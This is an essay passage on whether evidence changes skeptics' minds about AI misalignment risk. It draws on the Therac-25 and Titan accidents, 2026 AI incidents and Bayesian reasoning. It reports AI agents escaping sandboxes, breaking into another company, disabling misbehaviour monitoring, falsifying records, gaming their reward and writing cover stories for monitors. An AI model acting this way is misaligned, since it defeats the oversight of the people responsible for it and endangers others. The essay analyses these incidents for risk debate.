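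That is a forecast about very unfamiliar systems, and OpenAI's new safeguards might prevent it. More money and better procedures can help a developer notice faults sooner and repair them more thoroughly, but more capable systems can hide faults more easily. In October 2026, after OpenAI had begun its repairs, *OpenAI agents disabled internal misbehavior monitoring system* (Rao, 2026) reported new incidents in which the agents had interfered with the safeguards themselves.

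## The Therac-25 and Titan accidents, two cases outside AI

Two accidents with other technologies show the whole path from a builder's misplaced confidence to serious harm, which AI incidents so far show only in part. The Therac-25, a radiation machine for treating cancer, gave at least six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. The Titan, a submersible that took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic, imploded in June 2023 and killed all five people aboard, including Stockton Rush, whose company had built it.

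The evidence about Titan is better than the evidence about the Therac-25. The U.S. Coast Guard investigated for two years, heard 26 witnesses in public and published its *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025). No government body officially investigated the Therac-25 accidents, as Leveson notes in *Medical Devices*. The fullest account is *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993) by Leveson and Turner, two computer scientists who worked from lawsuits and regulators' files. They had little access to the manufacturer's internal records, so its beliefs must partly be inferred.

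### Trust in the Therac-25's software

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, made the Therac-25, which could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. Producing X-rays took an electron beam about 100 times stronger than the one used for electron treatment. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each kind of treatment. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient could receive a lethal dose.

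An earlier model, the Therac-20, had separate circuits and mechanical locks to prevent this. AECL left many of these safeguards out of the Therac-25 and relied on software checks. One programmer had written the software over several years, partly by adapting code from older machines. AECL seems to have done little testing of the software separately from the hardware.

In March 1983 AECL carried out a safety analysis that left out programming errors, because it reasoned that extensive testing had reduced them and that software does not wear out. The lack of wear is irrelevant, since a programming error is present from the start and can cause harm whenever the right conditions occur. The analysis put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion and gave no justification for the figure.

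AECL did this before any known accident, so it had no injuries to explain away, and its trust in the software was probably sincere. Cost may also have mattered, since Leveson and Turner note that companies drop hardware safeguards to save money or because they have more faith in software.

### Telling hospitals that an overdose was impossible

| Date | Hospital | Harm to the patient | AECL's response |
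|---|---|---|---|
| June 3, 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | Lost a breast and the use of an arm | Told the hospital's physicist that the fault he suspected was not possible |
| July 26, 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | Severe hip damage (the patient later died of cancer) | Blamed a small switch and modified it |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Chronic skin ulcer and lasting scars | Wrote that neither a malfunction nor an operator's error could have caused the injury |
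| March 21, 1986 | Tyler, Texas | Paralysis, and death five months later | Reportedly said an overdose was impossible and suggested an electrical problem |
| April 11, 1986 | Tyler, Texas | Brain injury, and death three weeks later | Reproduced the fault once the hospital explained how |
| January 17, 1987 | Yakima, Washington | Burns, and death in April | Found a different software fault |

After the Hamilton accident, AECL claimed that its modified switch had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer, but it also admitted to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it could not be sure of the cause. Staff at Yakima had seen the safety claim, which was one reason they did not suspect the machine when a patient developed a striped burn. They looked for other causes and x-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes.

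Their reasoning was sensible given what AECL had told them, including that there had apparently been no similar injuries. To use invented numbers, suppose a hospital is 99% sure the Therac-25's design is sound, a faulty design would overdose one patient in 10,000, and one patient in 100,000 gets a similar burn for a reason unrelated to the design. After one burn, a sound design is still about nine times as likely as a faulty one. A second burn at another hospital makes the two about equally likely, and a third makes a faulty design about 13 times as likely as a sound one. Each hospital knew only of its own case, but AECL could put the cases together.

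AECL did not do so. By the time of the first Tyler accident it knew about Hamilton and Yakima, and by its own account it learned of the Marietta patient's lawsuit that month. Yet Fritz Hager, the Tyler physicist, said AECL's staff told him they knew of no overexposures. That is hard to explain as an honest mistake, though poor record-keeping could account for some of it, since AECL had no reliable way of following up reports.

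Operators had little chance of noticing the danger. The machine often stopped for harmless reasons, and one clinic saw about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. During the first Tyler accident, the radiation sensors were overloaded and the display showed far too low a dose, so the operator pressed the key to proceed. An operator involved in one of the overdoses testified that her training had led her to believe an overdose was virtually impossible.

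### What forced the redesign

Hager and the operator found the first fault by experiment. The operator had typed "x" for X-ray by mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electron. If she finished the correction within about eight seconds, the software moved the turntable into position for electrons but kept the beam settings for X-rays. AECL's engineer could not reproduce the fault until Hager told him to type faster. AECL then measured a dose of 25,000 rads, compared with about 200 for a normal treatment.

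AECL's first remedy was a letter asking hospitals to remove the cap from the "up" key and tape over the contacts. The FDA objected that the letter did not describe the defect or its hazards, and on May 2, 1986, it declared the machine defective. AECL proposed a series of corrections and said in September that they would improve safety by "many orders of magnitude".

In January 1987, before hospitals had received the corrections, the second Yakima accident exposed another fault. A software counter returned to zero on every 256th pass, and the software skipped a check on the turntable whenever the counter was zero. The FDA now doubted that anyone could find every such error. In February, American and Canadian regulators had AECL tell hospitals to stop routine treatment with the machine. The final plan, in July, added hardware that could stop the beam without relying on the software.

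AECL could have acted much sooner. A consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended an independent sensor for the turntable in September 1985, and Canada's regulator asked for one that November. AECL announced the sensor in February 1987, after four more overdoses. Leveson and Turner conclude that the hospitals pushed for the fixes and that AECL was slow to respond.

The Therac-20 allows something close to a controlled experiment, because its software was about as faulty as the Therac-25's but it still had the protective circuits that AECL removed from the Therac-25. A physicist at the University of Chicago noticed that his Therac-20 blew fuses whenever a new class of students used it. He traced this to the same software error that had killed two patients in Tyler. The students' unusual ways of editing had triggered the error repeatedly, but the protective circuits kept the beam off. Without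 those circuits, the same error was deadly in the Therac-25. Their removal was not the only cause of the accidents, since better handling of the early complaints could also have prevented later overdoses.

### Titan and outside certification

Rush's company, OceanGate, wanted to take five people at a time to the Titanic, about 3,800 meters down. It built Titan's hull from carbon fiber and glued it to titanium ends. Submersible builders usually have their designs checked by a classification society, an independent body that sets engineering standards. Rush had followed this practice with his first submersible, Antipodes, which he bought used. He refused to do so for Titan, claiming classification societies held back innovation.

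Rush also avoided government inspection. OceanGate called its customers "mission specialists", which the U.S. Coast Guard considers an attempt to get around the rules for passenger vessels. In 2017 an employee who was also a Coast Guard reservist warned Rush that the planned Titanic dives would be illegal. According to the reservist's testimony, Rush replied that he would operate in international waters and could "buy a congressman" if necessary. Rush considered registering Titan in the Bahamas, but the authorities there required certification and OceanGate never followed up.

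The objection that certification slows new designs has some merit. Industry leaders told the investigators that the Coast Guard's 150-foot depth limit for inspected passenger submersibles stifles new ventures and may encourage operators to avoid the rules. But OceanGate did not replace the outside checks with thorough ones of its own. It never properly established how many dives the hull could survive. The hull that later imploded had been tested in a pressure chamber, but it had made only 11 test dives in open water, none deeper than 170 meters, before it carried passengers to the Titanic.

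### The warnings of 2018 and 2019

In January 2018 OceanGate's director of operations inspected Titan's first hull and raised safety concerns. Rush acknowledged at a meeting that he had hired the director for his careful approach, but said it was now "fundamentally opposite of the approach that I want to take". OceanGate fired him soon afterward. He filed a whistleblower complaint with the federal workplace safety agency, which did not investigate in time. The U.S. Coast Guard calls this a missed opportunity to intervene before OceanGate tested the hull at sea.

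That March, specialists connected with the Marine Technology Society drafted a letter warning that OceanGate's "experimental" approach could end in catastrophe. The society never formally sent it because its board thought the letter went beyond the organization's rules, but Rush received a draft. He phoned the chairman of the society's submersibles committee to complain and said he was leaving the group.

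Evidence did change OceanGate's plans once. In April 2019 an experienced submersible operator heard loud cracking during a test dive and told Rush that the hull might have a defect. Rush continued the tests. OceanGate's director of engineering then reviewed the sensor data and refused to approve that year's Titanic expedition. In May an inspection found a large crack. OceanGate used the hull for at least one more crewed dive and retired it only after tests at an outside facility confirmed the damage.

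Rush also fired the director of engineering. The position was vacant in 2023, and the U.S. Coast Guard interprets the vacancy as a way to ensure that nobody could block the expedition. But OceanGate was short of money and its last director of engineering had resigned, which may explain the vacancy instead. Either way, the company had no director of engineering to object, and only that kind of objection had ever stopped Rush.

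### The missed signs of hull damage

OceanGate's main substitute for certification was a monitoring system that used microphones to detect breaking fibers and strain gauges to measure how much the hull deformed. Rush said that a new hull would make noise at first and then become quiet, and that any later noise would give ample warning of danger.

On July 15, 2022, at the end of dive 80, people in Titan heard a loud bang. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) later concluded that layers of the carbon fiber had probably separated, according to Popular Science's *OceanGate’s ‘Titan’ went on 7 dives with a damaged hull before implosion*. Titan imploded on dive 88.

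The system had recorded the damage. A hull deforms more as it goes deeper, so detecting a change requires comparing strain readings from the same depth on different dives. OceanGate plotted strain against time instead, which hid the shift after dive 80. But the microphone readings were easy to interpret. The hull had become quiet in 2021 and was noisy again in 2022, exactly the pattern that Rush had described as a warning. The U.S. Coast Guard could not tell whether OceanGate had failed to look at the readings, misunderstood them or ignored them. The NTSB's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025) also criticizes the company's analysis of the data.

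When a contractor passed on passengers' concerns about the bang and raised other problems, an OceanGate director told her she had a bad attitude and lacked "an explorer mindset". The company sent her home before her contract ended.

Rush may also have wrongly concluded from Titan's successful dives that it was safe. Even if each dive had a 5% chance of killing everyone aboard, there would be about a 60% chance of completing ten in a row safely. The risk was probably also rising with each dive, because repeated pressure weakens a hull of this kind.

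### What Rush's presence aboard proves

Rush piloted the final dive himself. If he had expected the hull to fail, he could have stayed on the support ship, so his presence is much stronger evidence that he was sincere than anything he said to customers. His presence doesn't show that he thought the risk was zero, since mountaineers and test pilots knowingly accept some chance of death. OceanGate's waivers listed death as a possibility.

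He was much less honest about the evidence. OceanGate counted the 49 dives of the scrapped first hull as part of Titan's record. When it canceled the 2019 expedition, it told customers that the support ship had withdrawn and did not mention the crack. A person can evidently be sincere about a conclusion while misleading others about the evidence for it. So if an AI executive has exaggerated the results of a safety test, that does not prove the executive secretly fears the model.

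Lack of money explains part of OceanGate's behavior. Rush lent the company $1.85 million in its last year, and the company asked employees to go without pay for a time. But some precautions cost little. Titan spent most of the winter of 2022–23 uncovered in a Canadian parking lot, through repeated freezing and thawing, after OceanGate declined the storage company's offer of a cover for $1,750. Few people who seriously doubted the hull would have declined the cover and then dived in the submersible.

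In the illustrative model in the first section, a builder who sees little danger spends nothing on safety, partly because it counts only its own financial loss. Rush, who died in the Titan accident, had his own life at stake and still skimped on precautions, so the threat of a lawsuit would hardly have deterred him more.

### The record of certified submersibles

According to the U.S. Coast Guard, commercial submersibles have a strong safety record because of established deep-sea practices, which Titan's operator ignored. The last deep-sea rescue was in 1973, when a multinational team saved two men trapped 480 meters down in the Pisces III. This record suggests that the deaths aboard Titan were not just a result of the unavoidable dangers of deep-sea travel.

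It is hard to tell exactly how much certification helps, because careful operators are more likely to seek it. Passenger submersibles that the Coast Guard inspects are also limited to 150 feet, a depth divers can reach. Shallow dives can go wrong too. A tourist submarine sank off Egypt in March 2025, killing six people, although its operator said its vessels met safety standards.

Between 1915 and 1963, the US Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat. It then introduced SUBSAFE, a program that certifies the parts that keep water out, and has since lost only one submarine at sea, the Scorpion in 1968, which was not certified. Better designs and training probably account for some of the improvement, but its size suggests that strict checks help even builders who already take the danger seriously.

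Other submersible builders' caution did not protect the people aboard Titan, because one builder who rejected the usual checks was enough to cause the accident. The same concern underlies the proliferation argument about AI.

### How far the comparison applies to AI

| | Therac-25 | Titan |
|---|---|---|
| The builder's belief | Well-tested software would not cause an overdose | The hull was strong, and its sensors would give warning |
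| The missing test | A safety analysis that covered programming errors | A study of how many dives the hull could survive |
| How the builder dismissed warnings | Blamed a switch or the hospital's wiring | Treated critics as opponents of innovation |
| What changed its behavior | A fault that a hospital could reproduce, then action by regulators | A visible crack and an outside test in 2019, but nothing before the implosion in 2023 |

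In both cases the builder yielded when it faced physical evidence that was hard to reinterpret and someone with the power to stop it. Expert arguments had much less effect. This suggests that a skeptical AI developer is more likely to respond to a failure that outsiders can reproduce than to a theory of why failure is likely. It also suggests that someone other than the developer needs the power to act on such a failure, and providing that power is one purpose of legal duties on AI developers.

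The two cases show how misplaced confidence can lead to deaths, but not how often it does, because both are famous for having ended badly. If 100 builders ignore expert warnings and five of them have disasters, a list of disasters will include only those five. Before the Titan imploded in June 2023, Rush could have passed for an innovator whom the experts had underestimated.

Both hazards were also well understood. Physicists knew what 25,000 rads does to a body, and engineers could calculate the pressure at 3,800 meters. AECL and Rush accepted that the danger existed and denied only that it applied to their own machines. Many AI skeptics doubt that the danger exists, and nobody can yet measure how close a model is to escaping control. If these skeptics are wrong, their mistake is more excusable than AECL's or Rush's, but it is also harder to correct by demonstration.

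Finally, the harm was local. AECL's machines injured patients at four hospitals, and regulators had only 11 machines to deal with. As with the early jetliners that LeCun cites, people could still investigate the accidents and correct the design, which they would not be able to do after a permanent loss of control over AI.

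## How skeptics responded to the AI incidents of 2026

The months after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were a rough test of whether evidence changes minds about misalignment risk. Most people who spoke with new urgency had taken the risk seriously before the break-in. The best-known skeptics blamed the break-in on bad engineering and kept their views.

The test is rough because AI also became much more capable during those months. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that in early September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and announced that a stronger model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Someone who grew more worried that autumn may have been reacting to the proof rather than the break-in.

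### Sam Altman's change of tone

In 2023, according to Forkast, Altman dismissed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development as "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause". In July 2026 he said on the podcast *Invest Like the Best* that the break-in was the first security incident he had felt "very viscerally", and that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

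He also said that OpenAI had paused training, which is better evidence than his words because a pause costs money. It is unclear how much this one cost. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the pause covered only some aspects of training, though the company's largest planned run was still on hold in late August. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* says the pause suggests that OpenAI was not inventing the danger, but that this would not follow if the company had needed to rearrange its chips anyway.

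Altman's change was partial. The break-in seems to have made him more willing to slow down, but no less willing to accept incidents. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed out in September that OpenAI had worked to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. In October Altman said the world might have to accept "some bad things happening", including major hacks, in return for AI's benefits, according to Nolan (2026), *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang wants ‘no incidents’ of AI cybersecurity*.

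### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On July 28, a week after OpenAI admitted its role, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signers included senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), and their number later reached 1,386. They warn of "a real risk" that AI will advance faster than people can understand or control it. They ask the US government to support international work on tools for slowing AI development, but they do not ask anyone to slow down yet.

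The letter shows that concern was widespread among senior staff. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, thezvi lists the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signers. But Zuckerberg did not sign, and he argued against a slowdown two months later.

But the letter is weak evidence that the break-in changed anyone's mind. Anthropic had called for a coordinated way to pause on June 4, before the break-in, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). If the break-in had been the main reason to sign, OpenAI's employees, who were closest to it, should have signed at the highest rate. A count from the day of publication, based on rough staff numbers from LinkedIn, gives these shares:

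| Company | Signers | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

Anthropic recruits people who already worry about AI, which explains the order better than the break-in does. Signing the letter was also fairly safe, since OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it and Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording.

The letter is vague enough for people with different beliefs to sign it. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, complained that it was "softpedaling" and that "emerging risks" could mean either today's security problems or human extinction. thezvi thinks the vagueness was deliberate and that fewer people would have signed a blunter letter.

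### Resignations and staff doubts

On September 8 the researcher Jacob Coxon announced he was leaving Anthropic. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence.

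Coxon gave up a job to say this, which makes his sincerity hard to doubt. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026), an AI researcher who works outside the leading labs, accepts that Coxon acted in good faith but considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing. He does think that AI-caused disasters, such as attacks on critical infrastructure, deserve debate. He also says that people inside the labs work with "a religious energy" that distorts their forecasts.

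David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, also quit. He argued in The Atlantic that AI labs should operate like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

By November the doubts extended to unreleased models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. According to these sources, the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Several employees said their executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

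Two dozen anonymous sources can't show what most of the roughly 16,000 people at the two companies think, and worried employees have more reason than others to talk to a reporter. Both companies said safety could slow their work. Anthropic added that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, which the Hugging Face break-in supports.

None of these people is known to have dismissed misalignment risk before July, so they are not examples of skeptics changing their minds. The break-in may have made them more worried or just more willing to speak.

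### The skeptics who kept their views

LeCun told Forlini in October that he had "zero concerns" about the year's incidents and that they were "totally preventable". He said the sandboxes, the sealed test environments meant to contain the agents, were "leaky and horribly designed". Park reports that later that month in Seoul, LeCun opposed a slowdown and said current AI was not smart enough to control humanity.

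Jensen Huang's statements do not clearly show that he became more dismissive of AI risk. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, contrasts his advice that labs should slow down if they feel out of control with his later claim that there was no chance of AI ending the world by 2030. But Huang gave the advice on September 14, according to Scribner (2026), in *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call*, and the 0% remark came out only four days later. The two statements are also compatible, since a person can believe that AI will not end the world and still think that a badly run lab should stop.

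Huang's apparent reversal is larger on speed, but he seems to have held throughout that individual labs may need to slow down while the industry does not. In CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed "as fast as we can"*, he urged companies to press on despite other leaders' warnings. On September 23 he again said that a lab without control of its model should not ship it.

Huang respected the people raising alarms more than he respected their forecasts. He praised Coxon's "great courage" and said that companies should take whistleblowers seriously. President Trump, who phoned him while he was on stage on September 14, called the scare a hoax. Huang told the same audience that failures of control at a lab are serious but don't show that AI is uncontrollable, according to Hwang's Korean report on the call.

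Huang defended his view partly by listing failed predictions. According to Long Yue's Chinese account of the event, these included claims that AI would replace radiologists within five years, that it would write 90% of code within a year, and that GPT-2 was too dangerous to release. The list is a fair reason to distrust exact dates. But Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's code, so the forecast about code was early but not foolish. And wrong forecasts about radiologists are little evidence of whether engineers can contain an AI agent.

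Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, responded to the attack on his company by asking for radical transparency and $100 million to help its users build cyber defenses, according to Astral Codex Ten. He also promoted the idea that an open-weight Chinese model had heroically defended the company, although the model had only analyzed the attack afterward and had not identified the attacker. Hugging Face benefits when open models become more popular. His response shows how easily people can fit an incident to a policy they already want, but it does not show what he believes about misalignment.

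### Four explanations of the break-in

The skeptics' best explanation is poor containment, and many worried people accept much of it. *After months of 'hell,' an OpenAI safety researcher highlights critical steps* (Forlini, 2026) describes a researcher who sees a wide gap between cybersecurity experts and AI safety researchers. Results from other tests also suggest that the setup matters a great deal. Anthropic found three break-ins in 141,006 test runs, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*. Britain's AI Security Institute, which had not told its models to stay off the internet, recorded unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. The tests differed in other ways, so the comparison is loose.

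The best reply to these skeptics is that flaws in a sandbox matter only if something inside tries to get out. A spreadsheet would do no harm in a flawed sandbox, but OpenAI's agents looked for gaps and found new ones within a day of the company's first repair. Britain's AI Security Institute also failed to contain its models. If a specialist body can fail, calling these incidents "preventable" is not very reassuring, and containment will have to improve as the models do.

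Other skeptics say the agents only followed instructions. In *Did OpenAI’s New Model “Go Rogue”?*, Newport (2026) notes that the test required models to attack computer systems, and they did. He blames OpenAI for leaving unpredictable software unsupervised. In *AI Isn’t That Dangerous*, Gyges (2026) writes that the agents "were told to hack into things" and picked the wrong target. Both are right about the general task, but the instructions required the agents to use the intended method, and nobody told them to break into another company or falsify records.

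LeCun, Newport and Gyges could answer that the agents were still pursuing the score OpenAI had trained them to pursue. Astral Codex Ten agrees and considers that "the whole problem". The two sides disagree about whether this behavior is an ordinary engineering fault or an early form of the danger Stuart Russell described with his coffee robot.

Newport published his article on July 27, a month before the detailed investigations came out. He described a model that came up with a quirky plan, and concluded that the incident revealed no surprising new ability. The later finding that about 1,200 agents had organized themselves into teams makes that conclusion much harder to defend.

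Some people on social media called the break-in a marketing stunt. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, whose author is engaged to an Anthropic employee, replies that OpenAI failed to notice for days while its models attacked a partner, and that the police got involved. Hugging Face also disclosed the intrusion before anyone knew that OpenAI was responsible. A more careful version of the theory, that OpenAI used a real failure to advertise its models' capabilities, is possible, but a company selling agents to businesses gains little from a reputation for losing control of them. LeCun also rejects the marketing theory, at least for talk of extinction, which he called "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine".

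The last explanation is that the incidents did little damage, which is true so far. 80,000 Hours, which considers loss of control the world's most pressing problem, accepts that the attack caused no major harm to Hugging Face or its customers, and says the same of later cases involving a gym's booking site and an Australian government healthcare site. Astral Codex Ten compares taking comfort from this to relaxing about a cancer diagnosis because the first symptom is a mild cough.

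The comparison works only if the danger will grow, which the skeptics doubt. A better reply is that the agents could have done more damage, but did little because they were only looking for information about a scorer.

People who worry about misalignment can overstate the evidence too. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, objected when colleagues said the break-in proved that current alignment methods don't work. He suspected that OpenAI had not applied those methods to some of the models involved. If so, the break-in shows what can happen without alignment training, but not whether the training would have prevented it.

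### Why the same evidence moves some people and not others

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, shows how reasonable people could see the same break-in and still disagree. It uses odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

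Suppose a person started out 20% confident that misalignment is a serious danger, which is odds of 1 to 4. They thought a break-in like this had a 60% chance of happening by now if the danger is real, and a 15% chance if it isn't. The break-in is four times as likely if the danger is real, so their odds should rise fourfold to 1 to 1, or 50%.

Another person might think careless companies would probably have had such a break-in anyway, with a 65% chance if the danger is real and a 50% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio would then be only 1.3.

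| Belief before the break-in | Belief after, with a ratio of 4 | Belief after, with a ratio of 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 1.3% |
| 20% | 50% | 25% |
| 90% | 97% | 92% |

People with middling estimates of the risk change them most. Someone who was already nearly certain can't raise their estimate much, which fits the reaction of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, who says he has imagined such events so often that they no longer affect him. Someone who starts at 1% and blames poor containment barely changes their estimate. Someone who truly believes the chance is zero can never change it, since zero times anything is zero. Huang's 0% was probably a figure of speech, and it covered only the years up to 2030.

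LeCun's unchanged view therefore doesn't prove that he is stubborn. The weak point is the choice of ratio, because a person who blames containment after a break-in may not have expected one beforehand. A skeptic who in June 2026 would have given controllable AI only a 5% chance of breaking into another company can't fairly raise that figure to 50% in August. In 2019 LeCun thought that only "unbelievably stupid" builders would leave out safeguards, which suggests that he did not expect much carelessness.

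People who knew how OpenAI worked had better reason for a low ratio, because the break-in mostly confirmed what they already knew about the company. Newport cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had received a warning about a possible "breakaway hacking incident", and that its staff were not surprised by the break-in.

More incidents should eventually persuade even a strong skeptic, but this could take a long time. With a likelihood ratio of 4 per incident, a person who starts at 1% needs four independent incidents to pass 50%, and with a ratio of 1.3 they need 18. The incidents of 2026 were not independent, because several came from the same kind of mistake in setting up tests.

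A small change in belief can still affect what a company does. In the illustrative model in the first section, a builder whose estimate of the risk rises from 1% to 3.9% increases its safety spending from about $320 million to about $590 million. One whose estimate rises from 0.1% to 0.4% goes from spending nothing to about $140 million. Both would still sound like skeptics in an interview, so a leader's public statements might not reveal the change.

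### Earlier changes of mind

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio both became much more worried in 2023 because AI was improving so fast, before any AI had broken out of containment. Hinton left Google that May and told the New York Times that he had once expected AI to take 30 to 50 years or more to surpass people, but no longer did. Bengio, who in 2019 had thought it reasonable to expect a solution to misalignment, signed the March 2023 pause letter after ChatGPT came out.

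Hinton had mainly thought the danger was far away, and rapid progress can disprove that belief. LeCun already expects machines to match people one day, so faster progress gives him no particular reason to worry.

Argument alone seems to move people less. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, published in 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptics. The worried group were all experts on the subject, while most of the skeptics were superforecasters. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% among the skeptics. Long discussions did not bring the groups much closer together.

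The participants then looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best candidates was a finding by an evaluation group such as METR that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The institute expected that learning whether this had happened would close only about 1 percentage point of the 20-point gap. This is partly because, under Bayes' rule, even evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 would raise the median skeptic's estimate only from 0.12% to about 0.5%.

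The two groups' forecasts were much closer over longer timescales. The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group a 40% chance, that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, such as by causing extinction or a major fall in population. Many of the skeptics evidently doubted that a catastrophe would happen this century more than they doubted that one could ever happen.

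### Predictions that could separate the two views

Skeptics and people worried about misalignment can both explain almost any result after the fact. Every escape involves a flaw in the sandbox, so a skeptic can always blame the sandbox. A worried person can dismiss good behavior by saying that the model is hiding its real tendencies. A fair test of the two views therefore needs predictions made in advance.

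Huang told Nolan that better containment and monitoring could have prevented all the incidents so far. He compared the solution to the way web browsers came to run each website in isolation from the rest of the computer. To test this, an outside auditor could certify a company's containers and monitoring before its tests begin, and the company could then record whether any agent escapes within a year. Suppose a skeptic gives a 5% chance of an escape and a worried researcher gives 30%. Because an escape is six times as likely on the worried view, seeing one would move a person who gave that view a 20% chance of being right to 60%, and a person who gave it 1% to almost 6%. A year without an escape would lower the first person's estimate from 20% to about 16%.

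Gyges also claims that smarter models get better at working out what people want and so make fewer mistakes of this kind. The people who spoke to Mills instead expect more capable models to get better at gaming their rewards and fooling their monitors. Researchers could test both predictions by comparing successive models in evaluations that the models do not recognize as such. The results so far are mixed. GPT-6.2 Astra rarely cheated in Gray Swan's scenarios, but Claude Fable 5.2 cheated far less in another test when told that the test was part of a benchmark.

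Ajeya Cotra's forecast has the clearest date. At the end of August 2026, she thought agents would probably be able to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company within about six months. If evaluators find that the best models still can't do this in March 2027, people who share her view should become less worried, at least about how soon the danger will arrive.

Gyges also points out that there was no other big incident between July and late November, and credits better supervision. The quiet months are also some evidence against the danger. Suppose a serious incident has a 30% chance of happening in any month if the danger is real and a 10% chance if it isn't. Someone who had reached 50% confidence in the danger in July would then drop to about 27% after four quiet months. The drop should be smaller if companies tightened their safeguards after July, because quiet months would then be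 likely whether or not the danger is real. But in October, OpenAI's agents were already interfering with some of those safeguards.

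## Whether later builders would still dismiss the risk

A skeptic who runs an AI company today may change their mind or leave, but other people will later be able to build equally powerful systems, and some of them may be skeptics too. According to the proliferation argument, one careful developer therefore cannot make the world safe. The best-known version of this argument is in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022).

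### From one careful project to a careless one

Yudkowsky points out that AI chips are everywhere and that researchers constantly publish better algorithms. He guesses that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to. Later, developers with a smaller and smaller share of the world's computing power will be able to as well. He thinks an agreement among all the powerful developers to hold back would only delay this, unless progress in hardware and software stopped completely everywhere.

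Yudkowsky argues that a careful developer can't avoid the problem by building only weak AI. Such a system might be as safe as a sponge, but it wouldn't stop a competitor from building something dangerous six months later. He concludes that the first developer to align a powerful AI would have to use it for a "pivotal act" that prevents everyone else from building a misaligned one. His example is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that train AI. He says he doesn't advocate this and uses it only to show roughly how powerful the AI would need to be.

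The argument depends partly on the premise that at least one later builder will still be careless about the risk. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that people who openly disdained talk of AGI safety were leading some large developers, and he named Facebook AI Research, where LeCun was then the best-known scientist. Mark Zuckerberg still plays down the danger, but by 2026 his company was having outside testers check a model for loss-of-control risks.

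This premise matters less to Yudkowsky, who expects even careful builders to fail, than to people who think a careful builder can succeed. If they are right, the main danger comes from builders who don't try to be careful, because they dismiss the risk, are racing, or don't mind if AI replaces people. The calculations below count only those who dismiss the risk, so they understate the number of careless builders.

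### How small chances add up

If each of *N* builders independently has a chance *p* of dismissing the risk, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − p)^N

| Chance that each builder dismisses the risk | 3 builders | 10 builders | 20 builders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 58% | 94% | over 99% |
| 5% | 14% | 40% | 64% |
| 1% | 3% | 10% | 18% |
| 0.5% | 1.5% | 5% | 9.5% |

The 25% row uses the rough share of AI researchers who dismissed misalignment risk between 2022 and 2024. Even if that share fell to 5%, a group of 20 builders would probably include a skeptic. The share would have to fall to about 0.5% to keep the chance of including one under 10%, and few professions agree that closely on an open question.

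The number of builders may also keep growing. If it does, the chance that a new builder dismisses the risk has to fall faster than the number of new builders grows, or eventually at least one will almost certainly dismiss it. Suppose three builders can make dangerous AI in the first year, each with a 5% chance of dismissing the risk, and the number of new builders doubles every year. If the chance for each new builder halves every year, each year adds about as much danger as the one before. The probability that at least one builder has dismissed the risk passes 50% in the fifth year and continues to rise toward 100%. If the chance for each new builder instead falls by three-quarters every year, that probability never exceeds about 26%.

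### Shared evidence and shared tools

Real builders do not form their beliefs independently. They read about the same incidents, hire people from the same companies and often use the same software.

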